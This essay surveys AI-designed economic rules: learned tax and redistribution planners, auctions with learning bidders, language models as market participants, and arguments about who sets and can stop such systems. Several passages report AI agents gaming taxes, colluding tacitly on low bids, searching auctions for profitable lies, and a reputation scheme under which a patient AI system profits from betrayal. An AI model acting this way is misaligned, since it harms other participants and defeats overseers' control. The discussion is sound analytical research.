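*The AI Economist* (2021) compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which bases tax rates on the distribution of income and on how strongly people respond to taxes. In one version of the game, the planner's score for equality multiplied by productivity was more than 12% higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. In another version, the planner's advantage over a copy of the US federal tax schedule was not statistically significant.

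In the objective, a 1% gain in equality roughly offsets a 1% loss of productivity. That is a value judgment, and the planner's success in the game doesn't make it right. Persuading voters to accept the resulting policy would also be hard. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original planner taxed every income level at more than 50%, and people with low incomes at up to 80%.

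The workers learned to game the taxes by moving income from one year to another, although nobody had programmed them to. A simulation can therefore expose some loopholes before a policy takes effect, but only those that exist in the game, where workers can't emigrate or hire an accountant. An early version of the research included human players, but Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal".

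### A redistribution rule chosen by vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), people judged the rules by voting. Four players receive coins each round and choose how many to put into a public fund. The fund grows by a fixed multiple, and a rule divides it among the players. In the unequal version, one player gets 10 coins a round and the other three get fewer.

Suppose the other three get 6 coins each and contribute them all, and the fund grows by a factor of 1.6. The table shows how many coins each player would have at the end of the round under three simple rules.

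| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player, contributing all 10 | Rich player, contributing nothing | Each poorer player, if the rich player contributes all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 11.2 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| By coins contributed | 16.0 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 11.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

Under equal division, the rich player does best by contributing nothing. The poorer players face a similar temptation, and in experiments contributions fell over time. Dividing the fund according to coins contributed encourages everyone to contribute, but it preserves the inequality, and the poorer majority disliked it. The third rule gives the rich player a reason to contribute and still divides the fund equally if everyone gives everything. But it would not work if the poorer players had only 2 coins each, because the rich player would end up with 6.4 coins by contributing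 everything and 10 by contributing nothing.

Testing every candidate rule on people would have been too slow. The researchers recorded people playing under ordinary rules, trained networks to imitate how they played and voted, and searched for the rule that won the most votes from these imitations. The result resembled the third rule but was harsher, returning almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. New human players tried this rule and an alternative, then voted between them. The learned rule got more votes than either the simple rules or rules applied by human players.

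Tacchetti and colleagues, including Raphael Koster, who co-authored the voting study, discuss the study's limits. A rule can win a vote and still be unfair to the player in the minority, and in this game the three poorer players could always outvote the rich one. The players also could not argue about the rules or propose their own. The researchers gave the network no memory of earlier rounds to keep its rule easy to describe, but this may have ruled out better rules.

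The imitations are another weak point because they copy people who played under older rules, and people may react differently to a new one. A follow-up project collected fresh votes each time it changed the rule. It started from a random rule and, after about seven rounds, produced one that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. In a single vote between two rules, a player has no reason to vote against her preference, but when voting is repeated and she knows that her behavior will train the next rule, she may vote or play differently to influence it.

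### Use outside the laboratory

In 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues described research on learned mechanisms as largely proof of concept. They noted that researchers did not consider such rules ready for real decisions, especially about wealth or public health. The tax and redistribution rules had run only in games, and Maruo and colleagues had tested their matching rule only on synthetic data.

Advertising has moved faster than taxation, and at least one shopping platform already runs a learned auction. An ad platform owns its auction, can measure its objective in money, and can test a new rule on part of its traffic. A tax authority can do little of this, and it would also have to persuade the public that a computer should help set taxes.

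### Bidding programs that settle on low prices

Researchers can also use simulated participants to test rules that people wrote. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs learned to bid by trial and error in repeated auctions. The programs settled on low bids more often in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Economists call this *algorithmic collusion*, even if the programs don't communicate and have no instructions to cooperate.

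The payment rule helps explain the difference. Suppose a program would pay up to $10 for an ad space and its rival usually bids $2. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the program does better by bidding $2.01 than $8. Each program repeatedly learns that its best bid is just above the other's, so after a period of experimenting they can easily return to low bids together. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other's bid, so the program would pay $2 whether it bid $2.01 or $8. It loses nothing by bidding high, and a high bid can still win if the rival raises its own.

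This is a practical concern for Google's first-price display auctions, where many buyers use learning software. The experiment does not show that prices have fallen there, because real auctions have more bidders, whose values change from one visitor to the next.

Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive. Information had helped bidders in the spectrum auctions punish their rivals, but the lowest winning bid doesn't identify a rival to punish. A bidding program can use it only to learn what it could have won.

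### Language models as bidders, students and traders

Three studies from 2026 used language models in place of human participants. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models bid in a sealed second-price auction and in a clock auction that leads to the same result if everyone is honest. Each bidder's value was a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. The table shows how far the average bid was below the bidder's value.

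| Model | Sealed auction | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

People in sealed second-price auctions usually make the opposite mistake and bid too much. But the models, like people, did better in clock auctions. Zhu and colleagues chose older models that made enough errors to study. When they tested more capable models, some already bid almost honestly and had little to gain from a simpler format.

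In deferred acceptance, a short explanation of why ranking schools honestly was safe cut the average error in the models' rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Telling the models to plan through the rounds or think about their opponents made their decisions worse overall. In the auctions, prompts that improved the models' bids did not improve the understanding of the rules shown in their written plans, so an operator cannot tell from an agent's explanation whether it will bid well.

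Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, act as job seekers, students and parents in small matching markets. Formal rules generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between the models. Under deferred acceptance, the models reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in a comparable experiment.

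But the models did not always rank more honestly under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under a modified form of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. Some models may have reported honestly by default, not because they had worked out that lying would not help them. Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, so the model might manipulate more with reasoning on.

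Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had language models trade the same goods under five sets of market rules. Four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best three trades create a gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. When a central program collected bids from both sides and matched them, the models achieved 88.6% of that gain. When randomly chosen pairs each made one offer, they achieved 56.4%.

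Different models did well under different rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the full gain with central matching but only 35.2% in a market where traders arrived one at a time and could accept or post offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% with central matching and 81.4% in the other market. A researcher who tested only one model could easily choose the wrong market for another.

These experiments give little support for using language models to forecast how people will behave. In the second-price auction, the older models' errors went in the opposite direction from people's, and in deferred acceptance the newer models reported their preferences truthfully more often than people do. Chupilkin also warns against treating the trading results as measurements of human markets. The models are more useful for finding possible weaknesses in a rule, which researchers can then test with people. The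 benefit of a clock, for example, appeared with both models and people.

### When AI agents take part

If people send AI agents to bid or apply for them, the agents become participants themselves instead of stand-ins for human ones. Strategy-proofness still protects them, because the proof depends on the rule and the participants' interests, not on how participants think. But the researchers in these experiments told each model exactly what to prefer, whereas a real agent might misjudge what its user wants and honestly report the wrong preferences.

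Agents are a greater threat to rules that work only because most people don't try to manipulate them. Conitzer and Sandholm warned in 2002 that once an expert had written a manipulative program, many unsophisticated users could run copies. Under the Boston mechanism, such programs could let every family strategize as well as well-informed parents do, which would protect sincere families from being outmaneuvered. But if every family strategized with full information, none would get a better school than under deferred acceptance.

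Learned auctions with a small amount of regret face the same threat. A method by You and colleagues took 1.19 hours to search for profitable lies in an auction with five bidders and ten items, compared with 217 hours for an ordinary search. They meant it for checking auctions, but a bidder's agent with a copy of the auction's networks and a good estimate of the other bids could use it too.

Exact strategy-proofness would not stop agents from colluding. If many bidders use the same model, their agents may respond to one another in similar ways, and over repeated auctions they might learn to keep prices low without communicating. A clock auction that shows who is still bidding would give capable agents more information to coordinate with. Zhu and colleagues' clock auction avoided this by not telling bidders when others dropped out.

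## Who should set the rules: arguments from 2019 to 2026

In most experiments with learned rules, researchers chose the objective, recruited or simulated the participants, and could end the trial whenever they liked. A government that let an AI system set rules for the public would have to decide who does each of these things. Economists and computer scientists have argued since 2019 about how to make that decision, starting with whether anyone can write down a good objective.

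### Every objective has gaps

A *complete contract* would specify what each party must do in every situation. Real contracts are never complete, because nobody can foresee every situation and some things that matter are hard to describe or check. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete in the same way.

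People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. A café owner who pays a waiter to clear tables quickly doesn't have to add a rule against taking plates from customers who are still eating. A robot rewarded for every plate has no such implied rule unless its designers provide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around them.

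*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract with a model would have to specify the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt, and there are far too many combinations to list.

Research on contracts also suggests that pursuing an incomplete objective too hard can be a mistake. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong reward for one task can draw effort away from another that is hard to measure. Suppose a translator can finish 30 pages a week carefully or 50 carelessly. If her employer pays by the page and cannot check her accuracy, she has a reason to be careless. A fixed weekly wage removes that reason, so it may produce better work even though it doesn't depend on how much or how well she translates.

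The comparison with human contracts is imperfect. An employee has his own interests, and a contract pays him to do something else with his time. Training an AI system on a reward also shapes what it later pursues. This gives designers more influence than an employer has, but it makes a badly chosen reward more dangerous. An employee who ignores unwritten terms may lose his job or his reputation, while an AI system has no wages to lose. Courts can hold the company behind it responsible but usually act after the harm. Britain's liver score was in use for more than four years before the health service corrected its bias against cancer patients.

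Unlike a contract, which binds people who agreed to it, a school assignment rule binds families who may have had no say in it. The norms that are supposed to fill the gaps may also conflict. In the dispute over global kidney exchange, supporters thought the program removed a financial obstacle, while critics thought it paid for a kidney. Even an AI system that understood both views perfectly would need someone to decide which one to follow.

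### Changing the rules around an AI system

Designers could also leave an AI system's goals alone and change the rules it works under. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, imagine two greedy agents sharing a cake whose owner wants them to have equal halves. If the agent that cuts the cake has to choose second, greed alone makes it cut fairly. For harder problems, they propose searching for rules by minimizing

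−*F* + *α* Σ regret(*i*),

where *F* measures the social value the designer wants and *α* sets how heavily to penalize rules that reward lying. This is close to RegretNet's objective, with social value in place of revenue.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not behave like the rational participants of economic theory and that values such as fairness are hard to define. Someone still has to specify *F*, so the approach still has the problem of incomplete objectives. The cake rule also assumes that the agents obey it. An agent strong enough to take the whole cake has an option that the model leaves out, as the bidders of 1996 did when they put market numbers in their bids.

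They also suggest rewarding a single AI system for its reputation, which they define as

new reputation = *λ* × old reputation + (1 − *λ*) × score for latest action.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, *λ* is 0.9, and a system with a perfect record does something terrible. Its reputation falls by 0.1. If it then behaves perfectly, its reputation is 0.09 below the old level after the next action, then 0.081, and so on. These losses add up to 1, as they would for any *λ* between 0 and 1. That is also the total the system would have gained from one good action. A patient system would therefore find a betrayal worthwhile if the betrayal gained it more than 1. Designers could give terrible actions scores far below zero, but they would have to recognize such actions when they happened.

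### Whose idea of a good outcome?

Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, argues that economists can bring a theory of justice into public policy without stating it, and uses Boston's school reform as her example. In matching theory, the goal is to satisfy preferences within limits set by priorities. Even the term "justified envy" contains a moral judgment. A family with low priority at every good school may envy many others, but by the theory's definition its envy is not justified.

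Philosophers distinguish *ideal theory*, which describes justice in a society where conditions are favorable and people follow fair rules, from *non-ideal theory*, which starts from existing injustices. Hitzig worries that a mechanism can put an ideal theory into practice in a city that is far from ideal. If every neighborhood had good schools and every family had the same information, following families' rankings might be enough for justice. But in San Francisco, a family's ranking could depend on whether it owned a car. The mechanism may then maximize something other than what policymakers wanted, and because it looks technical, people may find it harder to object on moral grounds.

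Economists can reply that they leave many moral choices to officials. A district can give disadvantaged children priority or reserve seats for them, and deferred acceptance works with either policy. Boston's officials rejected top trading cycles for their own reasons, and the superintendent defended the new rule as fairer, so the technical proposal did not prevent a moral debate. Following parents' preferences also has a moral justification, since parents often know more about their children than a school board does.

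This answers only part of the criticism, because officials who choose between two ways of satisfying preferences have already accepted that satisfying preferences is the goal. San Francisco's board did not accept this in 2020, when it left school choice out of its goals. Economists still helped the district design zones to suit those goals, so market design does not require officials to put preferences first. The risk is that officials will do so without noticing that they could have chosen other goals.

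### Repairing an institution on its own terms

Sönmez starts from an institution's goals instead of the economist's. He calls his method *minimalist market design* and compares it to surgery or car repair. The economist works out the institution's mission, often by studying its history, and checks whether the current rules achieve it. If they don't, she finds the parts responsible and changes only those.

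The method is also a way to persuade people. Governments that commission economists usually want reform already, but Sönmez often approached officials who had not asked for help and had reasons to keep the existing system. If he could show that a rule defeated their own aims, they could accept his criticism without giving up those aims.

Sönmez credits the method with a liver exchange in Turkey and with the US Army's 2021 reform of how it assigns cadets to specialties. During the pandemic, 15 states allocated Covid vaccines through reserve systems, which set aside part of the supply for particular groups. He says a 1995 judgment on affirmative action by India's Supreme Court caused 25 years of litigation, and that the method predicted both that the court would abandon the judgment and what it would require instead. This is his own account of his successes, although he also describes failures,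 including an earlier attempt to reform the Army's system. The Indian case is the most persuasive because a prediction is harder to adjust afterward than a claim of influence.

A method that takes an institution's mission as given can make a bad institution more effective. If an economist applied it to Google's ad auction and took revenue as the mission, she would look for whatever was limiting revenue. Sönmez defines the mission by the objectives of decision makers, operators and other stakeholders involved in the institution's design, so the objectives of advertisers who are only subject to the rules might not count.

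Deferring to the people in charge can also preserve their mistakes. New England's kidney exchange left out compatible pairs because its designers deferred to the doctors, which may have prevented many transplants. Yet the doctors might have rejected a more ambitious design, and an economist or AI system that replaces officials' aims with its own has no more authority than they do. Minimalism at least keeps changes small enough for people to check.

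### Voting on the objective

If neither experts nor officials should choose the objective alone, the people subject to the rules could vote on it. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for this called *Social Environment Design*. Participants report which objective they want, and a voting rule combines their reports. An AI planner then writes rules, such as tax rates, to maximize the resulting objective. People live under the rules for a while and then vote again, and each new round starts from the situation the last one left.

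The planner can change the rules only within a limit *δ*. If *φ*₀ is the initial policy, *φ* is the new one and *D* measures the difference between them, the planner must keep *D*(*φ*₀, *φ*) ≤ *δ*. This constraint is related to minimalism but stated mathematically. If the planner measured each change from the latest policy instead of the initial one, small changes could add up, as Google's price increases did.

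Three policies for three people show why the choice of objective matters. *Nash welfare*, one of the objectives that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest, is here the cube root of the product of the three incomes.

| Policy | Incomes | Total income | Nash welfare | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 1 | 22 | 4.8 | 1 |
| B | 9, 6, 3 | 18 | 5.5 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4.0 | 4 |

The planner would choose policy A to maximize total income, B to maximize Nash welfare and C to maximize the lowest income. If the three people held a majority vote on whether to maximize total income or the lowest income, the first two would choose total income, and the third would get 1 instead of 4. The framework does not require majority rule, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think this flexibility could help protect minorities, though they leave open which voting rule would do so.

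The paper illustrates the framework with a computer game in which players pick apples from trees that never recover if players strip an area bare. A planner taxes the harvest and shares the proceeds equally to maximize a weighted combination of the total harvest and the smallest individual harvest. In this version, the program assigns each player a level of selfishness and uses the average as the weight on the total harvest, instead of having the players vote. The paper supplies code for the game but no experimental results, so it doesn't show that voting on objectives works.

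Real voters could also misreport. If people named the weight they wanted and the program averaged their answers, anyone could pull the result toward her preference by exaggerating. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues leave it to future research whether the planner could give voters a reason to answer honestly. Their formal voting rule also takes the planner's preferences as an input and may ignore everyone else's, because they wanted the framework to include auctions that maximize only the seller's revenue. An operator could therefore adopt the framework without giving participants any power.

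### Conditions for a learned rule

Tacchetti and colleagues are hopeful about learned mechanisms because economists' formulas often assume that people calculate rationally. A neural network can instead learn from how people actually behave, and its search can include rules that no economist would have thought of. They imagine AI systems as "intelligent institutions" that propose better ways for people to cooperate.

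Tacchetti and colleagues attach conditions to this hope. Researchers have to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them, perhaps by choosing participants carefully or selecting representatives by lot, and the rules should be transparent enough for people to understand. They also consider voting a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope language models will help people reach agreement through discussion. Coleman Advocates made a similar point when it asked San Francisco for town halls.

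Even a rule that people want may be designed for behavior that has since changed. If the planner and the participants learn at the same speed, the planner is always responding to past behavior. One remedy is to let simulated participants adapt fully to each rule before the planner revises it. But programs that imitate past behavior cannot predict a sudden collective change. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which spread much faster once enough people had them.

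Requiring people to understand the rules may also remove much of what makes neural networks attractive. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that a network's power and people's ability to interpret it may be fundamentally at odds. One way around this is for the network to find a rule and people to write it down, as economists did when they turned RegretNet's single price into a theorem. The redistribution rule that won players' votes was also partly familiar, because dividing a fund according to the share of their own coins that people contribute resembles a principle political philosophers call liberal egalitarian. A legislature could debate and adopt such a rule without handing any decision to a computer.

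### Hidden voting rules in AI training

AI developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models, often without deciding how to combine them. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a model to predict their choices. This method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which researchers also used to score imaginary kidney patients. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that when people disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, the method implicitly applies the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank.

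Suppose three people rank answer A first, B second and C third, while two others rank B first, C second and A third. An answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second. A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so the model learns to rank B first, although three of the five people prefer A to both alternatives. Without C, A would have won three to two. Whoever chooses which answers to compare can therefore influence the result.

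Suppose the two people in the minority preferred A to C. Honest rankings would have given A 8 points and B 7, so they changed the winner from A to B by falsely ranking A last. The developer would see the same data whether that ranking was sincere or strategic, and could mistake manipulation for a reasonable compromise.

An and Du set out 18 open problems, including several about power. They ask who should choose the principles a learned voting rule must satisfy, how much weight each should get, and how other people could challenge those choices. Some developers train models on a written list of principles, called a *constitution*. The list replaces many individual judgments with a few general ones, but someone still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict.

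Inspecting a learned rule is harder than checking whether it usually gives the right answer. In research that An and Du review, neural networks learned to pick the same winners as a known voting rule, but in unfamiliar cases they often broke the principles that define it. An inspector who tested only typical elections would miss these failures.

The comparison with elections has limits, as Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig pointed out in 2024. Voters choose among a fixed set of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an unlimited number of different answers and keeps changing as developers train it. Theorems about voting therefore identify possible problems in AI training but do not prove that they occur. The people who compare answers may also not represent the model's users, and unlike an electorate, they cannot vote the developer out. If a developer published its voting rule, users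 would know whose preferences had won but would have no more power to change the result.

### Inspecting, contesting and stopping

The table compares the proposals that come closest to a working system on four questions about power. Some answers are inferred from how a proposal works rather than explicitly stated.

| Proposal | Who chooses the objective? | Who may inspect the rules? | Who may contest a result? | Who can stop the system? |
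|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist market design | The people who run the institution | Officials, who have to approve the change | Whoever could before | The same officials |
| Learned mechanisms | Participants, but researchers decide who votes and how | The public, if the rule is understandable | Unclear | Unclear |
| Social Environment Design | Voters, possibly with the planner | The public, through explanations of each policy | Voters, in the next round | Undecided |
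| Learned social choice | Open problem | Auditors, with better tools | Open problem | Unclear |
| Incentive compatibility | The human designer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The proposals focus much more on choosing objectives than on helping someone whom a rule has treated badly. A vote on next year's objective cannot replace an appeal. Sarah Meredith, the liver patient with no right of appeal, needed someone who could review her case while she was still waiting for a transplant. She would have been no better off even if patients had voted for the score's objective.

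The right to inspect a rule doesn't include the right to contest it. The court order in the Google search case entitles a committee and several governments to reports about changes to the ad auction, but an advertiser who thinks a new rule is unfair cannot use those reports to have it reversed. Appeals matter because if every objective has gaps, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue, it will fail to cover some people's situations, and a person who hears their complaints can notice what the designers left out.

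Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say the ability of human experts to intervene when an AI planner's policies go wrong is "still to be determined". Boston's superintendent could withdraw the computed start times within two weeks because he had the authority and the old schedule was still running. It would be harder to stop a planner that had been rewriting tax rules for years. Each round of Social Environment Design starts from the results of the last, so switching off the planner would not restore the savings or jobs that people had lost under its earlier rules. Officials would also need other rules to replace the planner's.
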